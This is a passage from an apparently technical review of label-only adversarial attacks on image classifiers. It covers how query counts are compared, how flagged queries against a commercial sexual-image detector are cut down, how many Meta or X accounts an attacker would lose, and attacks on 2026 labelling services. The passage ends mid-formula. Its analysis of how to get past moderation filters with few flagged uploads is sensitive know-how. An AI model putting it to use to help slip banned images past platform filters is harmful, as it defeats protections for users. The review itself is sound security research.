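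The starting image can change which attack looks better. For one picture of a car, the Boundary Attack did better when started from one photograph of a dog, while Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump did better when started from another. Vo and colleagues attribute such results to local minima, which are points on the boundary that are closer to the original image than neighboring boundary points are, but not the closest overall. To illustrate this, they used an artificial two-dimensional boundary and ran each attack on it 100,000 times from the same starting point. The Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found the nearest point, and HopSkipJump found it in 2.5 percent of runs. From other starting points, all three could find it.

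In a hard case, the attack never succeeds from the given starting point, however many queries it makes. The attacker may have to start again from another picture, and the total should include the queries from the abandoned run. A median can hide these failures, since it stays the same whether the worst 40 percent of images end slightly above the threshold or far from it. Vo and colleagues therefore also report the mean distance and the success rate at several thresholds.

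### Tuning

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) tried many settings for each attack and kept the best. The right settings usually shortened the distance by a factor of about 1.5, and in one case by a factor of 15. They conclude that choosing good settings often helps more than using a stronger attack. On a flat boundary, where halving the distance takes four times the queries, shortening it by a factor of 1.5 takes about 2.3 times the queries. That factor is nearly as large as the difference between the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump in the 2023 comparison.

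An attack's best settings depend on its query budget. The Boundary Attack uses success rates to adjust its steps, but *Guessing Smart* found these rates too noisy to be useful below 15,000 queries. The paper's own attack shortens the steps after each failure and restores their original size after a success. This works well early on but wastes queries after about 10,000, because the original size is then too long. An attack tuned for 1,000 queries may therefore do badly at 100,000, and vice versa.

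Researchers also tend to tune their own attack more carefully than the older ones they compare it with. Some don't run the older attack at all. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* reports that its attack needs 24 times fewer queries than Opt, but it copies Opt's average of 71,100 queries from the paper that introduced Opt. Chen and colleagues' medians imply roughly 13,000 queries for Opt at about the same L2 distance of 7. The two figures needn't agree, since one is a mean and the other a median, but the factor of 24 clearly depends on which is used.

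### Which queries enter the count

A paper that counts the Boundary Attack's steps instead of its queries may report only half the true number. Leaving out binary searches can distort the count far more, because attacks rely on them to different degrees. Debenedetti and colleagues found that these searches, which find the distance to the boundary along a line, use 98 percent of Opt's queries, 64 percent of RayS's, 23 percent of Sign-OPT's and 7 percent of HopSkipJump's, while the Boundary Attack makes no such searches.

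If a researcher counted only the other queries, Opt's total at an L2 distance of 10 would drop from 9,731 to about 195, but HopSkipJump's only from 1,752 to about 1,630, and Opt would move from last place to first. An omission this large would be hard to miss, but leaving out only the queries before the first wrongly labelled image could still change the order of attacks that finish in a few hundred queries.

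### Median, mean and failed images

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* gives a mean of 14,217 queries at an L2 distance of 6.98 and a median of 4,020 at a distance of 12.3, which differ by a factor of 3.5. Part of the gap comes from the different distances, since reaching a smaller distance takes more queries. On the original example image, however, reaching the smaller distance took only about 1.6 times as many queries as reaching the larger one. If other images behave similarly, much of the remaining gap comes from comparing a mean with a median, because a minority of images that need many queries raises the mean but barely affects the median.

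To estimate the bill for many images, a reader needs the mean, since the total is the number of images times the mean.

The median of 4,020 also leaves out every image on which the attack failed within 30,000 queries. If the attack had succeeded on 80 percent of the images, the median over all images would be the 62.5th percentile of the successful runs, which is higher. *Guessing Smart* avoids this by counting failures as unfinished runs, so it gives no median for an attack that succeeds on fewer than half of the images.

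Leaving out failures can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, two attacks try the same five images with a budget of 10,000 queries each.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| 4 | failed | 4,000 |
| 5 | failed | 6,000 |
| Median of successful runs | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Median of all images | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Queries paid for per success | 8,667 | 3,200 |

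Attack A looks better than attack B if the researcher excludes failed attempts from the average query count, and worse if the researcher includes them. The two attacks average the same number of queries on the three images that both solved, so A appears to lead only because its average leaves out the two difficult images it failed on. At $1.50 per thousand queries, including those from failed attempts, each success costs $13.00 with A and $4.80 with B.

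### Files with 256 brightness steps

Ordinary image files store each brightness value in 8 bits, which rounds it to a whole step. Most laboratory attacks ignore this rounding. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the binary searches in the attacks they tested look for differences far smaller than one step, and that many attacks need substantial changes before they work on a real service.

RayS changes every pixel value by the same amount, so in any one direction there are only eight different image files to try for changes of up to 8/255. At its default precision of 0.001, the search would distinguish about 31 positions in that range. When pixel values can change only in whole steps of 1/255, RayS can't detect an improvement smaller than one step. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore set the precision to 1/255 when attacking a commercial detector, which made the perturbations larger.

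Rounding degrades HopSkipJump's averages more because it erases the tiny test changes that both HopSkipJump and QEBA use. If the image at the boundary is already a valid file, all 100 test copies round back to that file, and the attacker uses 100 queries without learning anything about the boundary's direction. Larger test changes survive the rounding but make the average less reliable.

An attacker can still locate the boundary precisely with ordinary files. Sitawarin and colleagues need about 40 queries to find two files that get different labels but differ by only one step in a single pixel. The difficulty is measuring the boundary's direction with changes smaller than a file can store.

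Coarser rounding can weaken an attack considerably. With 16 brightness levels instead of a continuous scale, HopSkipJump's mean distance in Sitawarin and colleagues' untargeted test rose from 3.6 to 9.7. With eight levels, the standard Boundary Attack in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* made no progress, while the version limited to smooth patterns reached a mean squared error of about 0.001 in 30,000 queries. Ordinary image files have 256 levels, so the effect on a service should be smaller.

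### Resizing and cropping

A customer may upload a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel photograph to a service whose network takes 224 by 224 pixel images, so the service must first shrink or crop it. Sitawarin and colleagues measured how this preprocessing affects untargeted attacks on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The table gives mean L2 distances on the uploaded image. In cells with two numbers, the first is for an attack that ignores the preprocessing and the second is for one adapted to the known preprocessing.

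| Preprocessing | Boundary Attack | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 5.3 / 4.6 | 6.5 / 5.8 | 4.2 / 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, keeping single pixels | 21.2 / 4.7 | 24.8 / 5.8 | 16.5 / 3.7 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, blending neighbours | 32.7 / 7.4 | 38.2 / 9.1 | 25.5 / 6.0 |

The simplest way of shrinking keeps about one pixel in 21 and discards the rest. An attack that doesn't know this changes the discarded pixels too, which adds to the distance without affecting the label. If the changes have the same average size everywhere, the distance grows by a factor of

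√(values sent / values used).

This is 1.14 for the crop and 4.6 for the simple shrinking. The measured factors are 1.14 to 1.17 and 4.4 to 4.6.

How much harder the attack has become depends on the measure. HopSkipJump's L2 distance rises from 3.6 to 16.5, but the larger picture has 21 times as many values, so the change is 2.4 brightness steps per value in both cases. Measured by mean squared error, this kind of shrinking makes the attack no harder. Blending neighbouring pixels makes it harder by either measure, because blending cancels part of the random noise. With blending, the change rises to 3.7 steps per value.

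More queries don't necessarily make up for not knowing the preprocessing. In tests of targeted QEBA with shrinking and with JPEG compression, the distance levelled off after around 10,000 queries, and the attack that ignored the preprocessing never got as close as the one that accounted for it. So multiplying a laboratory count by a fixed number won't give the count for a service.

Finding out how a service preprocesses images takes extra queries. On public models hosted by Hugging Face, Sitawarin and colleagues needed about 50 queries to identify a common kind of resizing, and 632 on average when the size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels. An attacker does this once per service, so these queries may double the count for an efficient attack on a single image but add little to the average over a thousand images.

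Knowing the preprocessing helps an attacker less when a service combines several steps. When simple shrinking was the only step, accounting for it reduced targeted QEBA's mean distance from 90.5 to 19.4. When shrinking was combined with cropping and rounding to 256 levels, accounting for the preprocessing reduced the distance only from 122.4 to 97.9.

Preprocessing also affects query counts for attacks prepared on substitute networks. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that researchers often fed their altered images directly into the target network, without its usual resizing and cropping. The images fooled the networks less often when those steps were restored. Such an attack may use only one query per image, but a lower success rate raises the number of queries per success.

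### What evaluation studies recommend

A benchmark can remove many of these differences by running every attack in the same software on the same images. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) did this for 29 attacks that use queries and 30 that rely on substitute models, with 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. Its rankings are more trustworthy than ones assembled from separate papers, but they describe laboratory networks, and the order could differ on a service with unknown preprocessing.

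Suya and colleagues criticise earlier surveys for drawing conclusions from published results based on different assumptions about the attacker. They recommend sorting attacks by what the attacker can see and already has, then comparing them on equal terms. In one case, a new attack that used substitute networks had beaten an older one that didn't. When Suya and colleagues gave the older attack substitutes too, the new attack no longer had an advantage.

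They also want researchers to compare attacks by running time. Studies of substitute-based attacks usually allow each method the same number of steps, although some methods take much longer per step. Given equal time, the faster methods can take more steps and succeed more often. Running time also matters for label-only attacks with substitutes, which may save queries by doing more computation on the attacker's own machine. An attacker who pays per query will accept the extra computation, but one who attacks a model on local hardware may not.

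Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting the number of flagged queries alongside the total, so readers can apply their own estimate of what each kind costs. They also urge designers of new attacks to account for the limits of image files.

For a reader to compare a query count with one from another paper, both papers have to state:

- the distance measure, the threshold and the size of the uploaded image;
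- the network or service, the date of the test, and any resizing, cropping, compression or rounding;
- whether the attack was targeted, and how the researchers chose the test images and starting images;
- what the attacker had besides the labels, such as substitute networks or knowledge of the preprocessing;
- the settings of every attack, including the older ones, and how much tuning each received;
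- the query budget, and whether the count includes start-up, binary searches, restarts and queries spent on tuning;
- the success rate, and the median and mean with a stated rule for failed images;
- the number of flagged queries, if the classifier is a filter.

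## A commercial detector of sexual images: counting flagged queries

A website that filters uploaded pictures usually charges no fee for an upload, but each picture the filter catches can count against the account that sent it. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure of an attack on such a filter. They counted how many of each attack's queries a filter would catch, and tested a modified attack on a commercial detector of sexual images.

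### Two costs for a query

Their formula adds a penalty to the cost that every query carries:

cost = all queries × base cost + flagged queries × penalty.

The base cost covers bandwidth, storage and any slowdown that a site imposes on heavy users. The penalty covers a suspended account or a blocked address. A query counts as flagged if the classifier labels the image as forbidden, whatever the image actually shows. A wrongly blocked photograph of a puppy therefore counts, while a forbidden picture that gets through does not.

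ImageNet has no forbidden categories, so Debenedetti and colleagues treated each picture's original category as forbidden. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach an L2 distance of 10 on ResNet-50.

| Attack | Flagged queries | All queries | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 1,752 | 54% |
| Sign-OPT | 1,528 | 2,873 | 53% |
| Boundary Attack | 3,843 | 4,555 | 84% |
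| Opt | 4,975 | 9,731 | 51% |

The attacks rank in the same order by total queries and by flagged queries, but the gaps between them differ. The Boundary Attack needs 2.6 times as many queries as HopSkipJump and four times as many flagged ones. Opt sends more than twice as many queries as the Boundary Attack but only 29 percent more flagged ones.

Score-based attacks usually have more queries flagged. They start from the forbidden picture and change it until the filter lets it through, so nearly every query before the first success is flagged. An attack prepared entirely on a substitute network has no queries flagged during preparation, but it succeeds less often.

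### Why the random walk can't avoid them

The Boundary Attack gets information about the boundary only by submitting a proposed image and checking whether the label is still wrong. When the target is a filter, every rejected proposal is a flagged query. Reducing the number of rejected proposals would require information about which directions lead away from the region the filter flags, and the attack can get that information only by sending queries.

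Shorter steps barely reduce the number of flagged queries. In the flat-boundary estimate of the random walk, about 88 percent of proposals are flagged at the step sizes that minimize total queries. At the step sizes that minimize flagged queries, 86 percent are flagged, and the attack needs only about 1 percent fewer flagged queries. Even shorter steps would be flagged less often, but each would bring the image so little closer that the attack would need more flagged queries overall. The measured share of flagged queries, 84 percent, is close to both estimates.

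Debenedetti and colleagues explain the difficulty in terms of information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and only when both answers are equally likely. When HopSkipJump tests random directions around a point on a flat boundary, each query gives one bit and half of the queries are flagged, so the attacker learns two bits per flagged query. The same calculation gives 0.75 bits per flagged query for the Boundary Attack, which has 84 percent of its queries flagged.

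An attack that measures distances can get much more information from each flagged query. Suppose the boundary crosses a line at one of 1,000 equally likely positions. Finding the right position yields about ten bits, and a suitable search finds it with a single flagged query.

### The egg-dropping puzzle

The search is the solution to an old puzzle in which someone drops eggs from a 100-floor building to find the floor above which they break.

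With plenty of eggs, the quickest method is binary search, which starts in the middle and halves the range after each drop. It takes at most seven drops, but about half of them break an egg. With only one egg, the person has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, which can take 100 drops. With two eggs, the person can go up ten floors at a time until the first egg breaks and then try the floors just skipped one by one, which takes about 20 drops in total.

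In the attack, the floors are positions on the line between a harmless picture and the forbidden one, and a broken egg is a flagged query. A binary search needs the fewest queries in total. A one-directional search, which starts at the harmless end, needs the fewest flagged ones. For their L2 attacks, Debenedetti and colleagues divided each line into 10,000 positions. If every position is equally likely, the average costs are:

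- about 13 queries for a binary search, half of them flagged;
- about 5,000 harmless queries and one flagged query for a one-directional search;
- about 100 harmless queries and two flagged ones for a search in two stages, the first in steps of 100 positions.

An attack can avoid more flagged queries when more of its queries go into such searches, and almost all of Opt's do. On ImageNet, one-directional searches cut Opt's flagged queries from 4,975 to 686, a factor of 7.3, but required 352 times as many harmless ones. Two-stage searches cut the flagged queries by a factor of 4.1 and increased the harmless ones by a factor of only 4.6. Opt still needed about 1,200 flagged queries, more than an unmodified HopSkipJump.

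Most of HopSkipJump's queries are single checks in random directions, which a better search can't improve. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced these checks with Opt's distance measurements. This cut the flagged queries by a factor of 1.6, to about 610, but raised the harmless ones from about 800 to 1.1 million.

The paper also proves that Opt's way of estimating a direction needs fewer flagged queries by a factor of d², which is about 23 billion for an ImageNet picture. The proof barely applies to attacks of a practical length, because it sets the number of distance measurements per step to the number of steps divided by d, which is less than one until the attack has run for 150,000 steps.

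RayS has the most favorable trade-off between flagged and harmless queries. It only has to establish that a new direction is clearly better than the old one, so it can often stop a search before reaching the boundary, without making any flagged queries. With two-stage searches and early stopping, it needed 1.8 times fewer flagged queries on ImageNet and 8 percent fewer harmless ones than the original, so it is better however heavily flagged queries are penalized.

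### The test on a commercial detector

For the live test, Debenedetti and colleagues chose a detector, unnamed in the paper, that rates each picture from 1 (highly unlikely to contain nudity or adult content) to 5 (highly likely). They counted ratings of 4 and 5 as flagged.

They used 200 ImageNet pictures that a different, openly available detector had rated as sexual with high confidence. This spared them from collecting new sexual images, but the pictures may not be typical of what a real attacker would want to upload. The earlier live tests of label-only attacks that they found used far fewer images, between three and five.

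They ran only RayS and a modified version of it with one-directional searches and early stopping, because no other attack they had tried reliably found small changes in under 500 queries. The table shows how many queries each version needed to reach a median L-infinity distance of 32/255.

| | RayS | Modified RayS |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged queries | 172 | 79 |
| Harmless queries | 53 | 232 |
| All queries | 225 | 311 |

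The modified attack needed 2.2 times fewer flagged queries but 4.4 times as many harmless ones. The paper reports that total queries rose by a factor of 1.21, but its own totals give 311/225, or 1.38. It does not explain the difference. The totals are the better basis for a cost estimate because they come with the flagged counts.

On these figures, the modified attack sends 93 fewer flagged queries but 86 more queries in total, so it has a lower total cost once the penalty for a flagged query is about as large as the base cost.

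The detector itself imposed no penalty for flagged queries, since its customers send it sexual images to have them detected. The provider charges the same for every query, so at $1.50 per thousand, the original attack would cost 34 cents per picture and the modified one 47 cents. The modified attack has an advantage only on a website that uses such a detector and penalizes its users for flagged images. An attacker can avoid the website's penalties during the search by practising on the provider's own interface, as Bhagoji and colleagues described.

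Since 32/255 is the median distance, half of the pictures still needed a larger change at this point. A change of that size is noticeable but leaves the content recognisable. On ResNet-50, the modified attack reached a median of 8/255 with 103 flagged queries, so the commercial detector was much harder to evade. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that the limits of 8-bit image files are the reason.

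### From flagged queries to accounts

Debenedetti and colleagues used Facebook's rules to convert flagged queries into the number of accounts an attacker would need. Under those rules, an account loses the right to post for one day after seven violations. If the attacker replaces each account at that point, the modified attack needs 79/7, or about 12 accounts, and the original needs 172/7, or about 25. The Boundary Attack, with 3,843 flagged queries, needs 549.

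The published rules leave some doubt about the right number to divide by. Meta's *Restricting accounts*, last updated in November 2024, still has the seven-strike rule. The first strike brings a warning, and the second to sixth restrict particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh stops all posting for a day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven and every later one for 30. An attacker willing to wait 11 days in total could therefore use each account for ten violations. But Meta's *Disabling accounts*, updated in July 2025, lets the company restrict an account for 30 days or remove it after five strikes. The table gives the number of accounts for all three limits.

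| Attack | Flagged queries | 5 per account | 7 per account | 10 per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified RayS, commercial detector | 79 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| RayS, commercial detector | 172 | 35 | 25 | 18 |
| HopSkipJump, ResNet-50 | 953 | 191 | 137 | 96 |
| Boundary Attack, ResNet-50 | 3,843 | 769 | 549 | 385 |

The first two rows aren't directly comparable with the last two, which are for a laboratory network and use a different distance measure. On a commercial detector, HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack would probably need more accounts than the table shows.

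All of these estimates assume that every flagged query earns one strike. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, the company decides whether to apply a strike based on the post's severity and context, and may count several posts removed at once as a single strike. Both practices would lower the number of accounts needed, but other rules would raise it. Meta disables an account after one violation in the most severe cases, such as child sexual exploitation, and tries to disable accounts that people create to get around its restrictions. A replacement account may therefore be disabled before its seventh violation, or even before its first.

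Each strike lasts a year, so an attacker with a single account can make only six flagged queries a year without reaching the seventh strike. At that rate, the modified RayS attack would take 13 years and the Boundary Attack 640 years.

Outsiders can't work out the penalty much more precisely. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, notes in *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* that the restrictions on Instagram accounts before Meta disables them are not public. The Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* describes the difference between a "severe" violation, which leads to strikes, and an "egregious" one, which ends the account immediately, as unclear and often contradictory.

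Debenedetti and colleagues also used the example of X, which suspended accounts after "repeated violations". They took this to mean five to ten. For sexual images this guess no longer seems right. X allows consensual adult nudity if the user labels it and doesn't display it prominently. X's *Your media settings* explains that users who repeatedly fail to label such pictures may get a permanent warning on their posts, and mentions suspension only for profile and header images. An attacker with an ordinary nude photograph would therefore risk little on X and have little reason to attack its filter. The penalty matters for content that X bans outright, such as intimate pictures shared without consent.

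Counting accounts may also understate the attacker's risk. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of research on such attacks, welcomes the attempt to reduce flagged queries but argues that even a few hundred are plenty to alert a defender. Besides suspending accounts, a site can slow its answers or have a person review the pictures. If that person recognises 79 blocked uploads as versions of one photograph, the attack may end even if the attacker has accounts left.

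### Harmless queries also cost something

*Rewriting the Budget*, by Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, makes the opposite complaint about the 2023 attacks, which is that they don't count harmless queries and send enormous numbers of them. It estimates that the modified HopSkipJump sends around a million harmless queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X, which then allowed 2,400 posts per account per day, a million queries would use up the daily limit of about 400 accounts. The 100 flagged queries would use up only ten accounts, at ten violations each.

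Their ratio of harmless to flagged queries is higher than in the original paper, where the modified attack sent about 1.1 million harmless queries and some 610 flagged ones. The objection also holds for the paper's figures, because the harmless queries would use up about 470 daily limits and the flagged ones would lead to the loss of 61 to 87 accounts for violations.

A suspended account is lost, however, while one that has reached its daily limit works again the next day. The attacker needs 400 accounts only to finish in one day. With ten accounts, a million posts would take about six weeks.

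The limit of 2,400 is also out of date for most users. X now allows unverified accounts 50 original posts and 200 replies a day. Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day* reports that accounts that pay for a blue checkmark are exempt, and heise online's *X* found that the old limit still applied to everyone on May 5, 2026. At 50 posts a day, a million harmless queries would use up 20,000 daily limits instead of 400. If replies pass through the same filter, the number falls to 4,000.

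This change affects which attack is most efficient. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that one account could send 1,000 to 10,000 times as many harmless queries as flagged ones, so they counted one flagged query as equal to that many harmless ones. Over a three-day attack, the old limit on X allowed 7,200 harmless posts for seven violations, a ratio of about 1,000. The new limit allows 150, or 750 including replies, a ratio of about 20 to 100.

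The modified HopSkipJump makes about 340 fewer flagged queries but 1.1 million more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as a harmless one. That ratio was within the range estimated in 2023, but it is far outside the range for an unpaid account today. The modified RayS attack is worthwhile at any ratio in either range.

### Splitting the search by the cost ratio

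Let c be the cost of a flagged query divided by the cost of a harmless one. Salmani and colleagues propose a search that tests the point dividing the remaining interval in the ratio 1 to c, measured from the harmless end. With c = 1, this is an ordinary binary search. With c = 9, it tests a point one tenth of the way along, so only one query in ten is flagged if the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval. As c grows without limit, the search becomes one-directional.

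For N possible positions, the paper proves that the expected cost is less than

2c · log(N) / log(c + 1),

rounded up to a whole multiple of 2c. A binary search takes log₂(N) queries, about half of them flagged, and so costs about c · log₂(N)/2 when c is large. Dividing the second expression by the first gives log₂(c + 1)/4, which is 2.5 for a ratio of 1,000. In the paper's own comparison at that ratio, a binary search also cost about 2.5 times as much. The advantage grows slowly, since a ratio of a million would only double it.

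The next table compares the estimated average costs of four searches over 10,000 equally likely positions. A harmless query costs one unit.

| Search | Flagged query costs 10 | Flagged query costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 73 | 6,700 |
| One-directional | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Two stages of 100 steps | 120 | 2,100 |
| Split by the cost ratio | 55 | 2,600 |

At a cost ratio of 1,000, the two-stage search from 2023 has a total cost about a fifth lower than the split by Salmani and colleagues, although they describe their split as the one that minimises the expected cost. A split of 1 to c makes flagged answers so rare that the search makes too many unflagged queries. The split's main advantage is that it adapts to the ratio, whereas the two-stage search has a higher total cost than a plain binary search when a flagged query costs only ten times as much as an unflagged one.

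Salmani and colleagues reduce the number of flagged queries in HopSkipJump's single checks by moving the centre of the test images slightly back from the boundary into the harmless region. They also give each flagged answer more weight in the average. Debenedetti and colleagues had thought such a reduction would be hard without already knowing the shape of the boundary.

Each harmless answer then carries less information, but the attacker can collect many more of them. For a flat boundary and a ratio of 1,000, the paper's formula for the best distance from the boundary implies that about one test image in 260 should be flagged, instead of one in two. The same budget then covers about 100 times as many test images, and the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is 2.3 times as large.

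In practice the gain is smaller. The table shows median L2 distances on one of the paper's ImageNet networks, first for the standard attack and then for the adapted one. All attacks in a column had the same limit on total cost, which ranged from 10,000 units at a ratio of 2 to 250,000 at a ratio of 1,000.

| Attack | Ratio 2 | Ratio 5 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 2.24 / 2.13 | 2.77 / 2.39 | 4.66 / 2.16 | 23.72 / 12.28 |
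| SurFree | 4.09 / 3.45 | 5.19 / 3.52 | 5.21 / 3.80 | 17.49 / 7.59 |
| CGBA | 1.21 / 1.15 | 1.42 / 1.33 | 2.22 / 1.58 | 9.97 / 6.23 |

Salmani and colleagues summarise the improvement as up to 40 percent in some settings, but several entries in the table show more, including a 57 percent reduction for SurFree at a ratio of 1,000. At a ratio of 2, HopSkipJump and CGBA gain only about 5 percent, as expected when the two kinds of query cost almost the same.

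These percentages refer to the distance at a fixed query cost. The saving in query cost at a fixed distance is larger because, on a flat boundary, the squared distance is inversely proportional to the number of queries. Reducing the distance by 40 percent is therefore equivalent to reaching the same distance at slightly more than a third of the query cost.

Even so, choosing a better attack can matter more than adapting a weaker one. At a ratio of 1,000, standard CGBA got closer to the original picture than adapted HopSkipJump. The budget in that column allows only about 500 queries of standard HopSkipJump, half of them flagged. At seven violations per account, those 250 flagged queries would use up 36 accounts and still leave the picture at a distance of almost 24 from the original.

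The adapted attacks also did better than the modified HopSkipJump of 2023 at ratios of 10,000 and 100,000, and when only flagged queries counted. Salmani and colleagues ran all these tests on their own networks, using untargeted attacks. Their method assumes that the boundary is nearly flat around the current image, and it adds a setting that may need tuning for each target. On a live filter, some of the tuning queries would be flagged.

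## Four image-labelling services in 2026: attacks with small budgets

DPAttack, a label-only attack from January 2026, reduced the number of queries needed to change a label on a commercial service to about 10 to 20. Its developers tested it with random ImageNet photographs on Imagga, Google Cloud Vision, Tencent's DetectLabel Pro and Baidu's General Image Recognition. Because the services charge fees, the developers compared it with only one other attack, from Wang, Zuo and colleagues' *ADBA* (2025), which needed tens or hundreds of queries.

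DPAttack had a higher success rate than ADBA on all four services at every threshold tested. On Tencent, with an L-infinity threshold of 0.1, the reported gain was "over 44%". This presumably means percentage points, because the paper uses percent elsewhere for the difference between two success rates. If so, ADBA succeeded on at most 56 percent of the images.

These counts are about one-hundredth of the 1,752 queries that HopSkipJump needed on ResNet-50 at an L2 distance of 10. Better search explains part of the difference, but the new test also allows a much larger change to the picture.

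### Comparing patterns without measuring them

ADBA and DPAttack, like RayS, move every pixel value up or down by the same amount, called the strength below. On a flat boundary, this restriction does not increase the L-infinity distance needed for a successful attack, because the smallest successful change already moves every value by the same amount.

A pattern search such as ADBA looks for the pattern that changes the label at the lowest strength, rather than nudging one image in random directions as the random walk does.

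1. It starts with every value going up, at a strength of 1, which turns the picture white.
2. It makes two candidates by reversing one block of the pattern in the first and the neighbouring block in the second. The blocks are halves of the picture at first, then quarters, eighths and so on.
3. It queries both candidates at the current strength. If neither changes the label, it drops both and moves on to the next blocks.
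4. If only one changes the label, that one becomes the new pattern. If both do, the program tries other strengths until one candidate changes the label and the other doesn't. The winner and that strength become the new starting point.

The attack succeeds once the strength is at or below the threshold.

RayS measures a candidate's distance to the boundary by binary search, which takes about 10 queries. ADBA only needs a strength that separates the two candidates. Suppose each candidate changes the label at the tested strength with probability a, independently of the other. The test then separates them with probability

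2a(1 − a),

which is highest, at one half, when a is one half. The best strength to test is therefore the median of the candidates' boundary distances. On average this takes two tries of two queries each, or four queries per comparison.

Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison on six ImageNet networks. The agreement with the formula is partly luck, because the average includes comparisons that ended after two queries when neither candidate was good enough. Testing at the median instead of the middle of the interval saved 6 to 20 percent of all queries.

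With 1,000 images per network, a threshold of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, ADBA's median query count ranged from 115 on VGG-19 to 273 on ResNet-50. The medians for RayS on the same two networks were 295 and 721. Both attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

### A starting pattern made from the picture

DPAttack replaces ADBA's uniform brightening with a pattern based on the picture's frequency content, which it builds without any queries. The program cuts the picture into small square blocks and calculates how much fine and coarse detail each contains, much as JPEG compression does. It then generates random noise that is strongest at the frequencies that vary most between blocks, converts the noise back into pixels and keeps only whether each value goes up or down. Photographs vary most at low frequencies, so the pattern consists of small patches in which the pixels change in the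 same direction.

On ResNet-50, this pattern changed the label at a median strength of 0.069, compared with 0.339 for ADBA's starting point.

The developers say the pattern works because networks react most strongly to the frequencies that vary most in photographs. On a transformer, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 to 0.93. On ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for the two colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness, the channel to which networks are most sensitive. The pattern still works well on ResNet-50, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

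The search then reverses whole patches, while ADBA's fixed blocks often cut through them. This leaves 6,000 to 20,000 units to search instead of 150,528 values. In a test on the transformer with 500 queries per image, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5 percent of images from a uniform start and 77.0 percent from the new start. The new search succeeded on 85.5 percent from the new start. From a uniform start, it did no better than ADBA's search because there were no patches to follow.

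The best block size for DPAttack depends on the network. The adaptive version tries several sizes on each picture, so it seldom succeeds in fewer than 20 queries. The fixed version uses the size with the highest average success rate in the tests and can succeed in five queries. The fixed version achieved the 44-point gain on Tencent. An attacker facing an unfamiliar service would have to guess the size or use queries to find it, and the query count doesn't include those.

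### What a success costs when failures count

DPAttack's developers average the queries over successful attacks only. For their test on ResNet-50, with 200 images and a threshold of 0.05, the table also counts the queries from failed attacks, on the assumption that each one used its whole budget. Each cell gives the success rate, then the total number of queries divided by the number of successes.

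| Query budget | ADBA | DPAttack, adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5%, 568 | 39.5%, 50 |
| 50 | 22.5%, 204 | 55.0%, 64 |
| 100 | 49.5%, 158 | 66.0%, 83 |
| 500 | 87.5%, 199 | 92.0%, 140 |
| 5,000 | 100%, 249 | 100%, 180 |

With a budget of 50, successful DPAttack runs averaged 23 queries, but the attack used 64 queries per success when failed runs are counted. DPAttack's advantage over ADBA is threefold at this budget and shrinks to 28 percent fewer queries when both attacks can run until they succeed. The last row is more relevant to an attacker who needs the attack to work on one particular picture, and the first row to someone who has many pictures and doesn't mind which of them work.

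Newer networks were harder to attack. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the adaptive version succeeded on 18.5 percent of images within 50 queries. Within 500 queries, it succeeded on 68.0 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for ADBA.

ADBA's median on ResNet-50 fell from 273 queries in its own paper to 102 in this test. The median for RayS also fell by a factor of 2.7, from 721 to 263, which suggests that the 2026 test used an easier copy of the network or easier images rather than better tuning of ADBA.

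The results for HopSkipJump are harder to believe. On ResNet-50 with a threshold of 0.05, Wang and colleagues reported that it succeeded on 12.7 percent of images within 10,000 queries, and in the DPAttack test it succeeded on 21 percent within 5,000. Chen and colleagues had measured a median L-infinity distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so well over half of their images would have met the threshold. Unsuitable settings seem the most likely cause of the lower success rates. The comparison between DPAttack and ADBA is more trustworthy than either paper's comparison with HopSkipJump.

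### How large a change the thresholds allow

A threshold of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps, and 0.1 is about 26. Both attacks change every value by the full strength, so the L2 distance for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is 388 times the strength, or slightly less if some pixels are already black or white. The distance is therefore 19.4 at a threshold of 0.05 and 38.8 at 0.1, so the L2 thresholds of 10 and 12.3 in earlier studies are much stricter.

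In the DPAttack paper's test on ResNet-50, Gaussian noise changed the label at a median L2 distance of 46.7, only a fifth more than the threshold of 0.1 allows. The new starting pattern needed a median strength of 0.069, so a single query at strength 0.1, before any search, should fool this network on more than half of the images.

The flat-boundary estimate shows why so little searching is needed. Let h be the L2 distance to the nearest boundary point. A random up-or-down pattern of strength r carries the image a distance of about r · z toward the boundary, where z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The label changes if

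r · z ≥ h.

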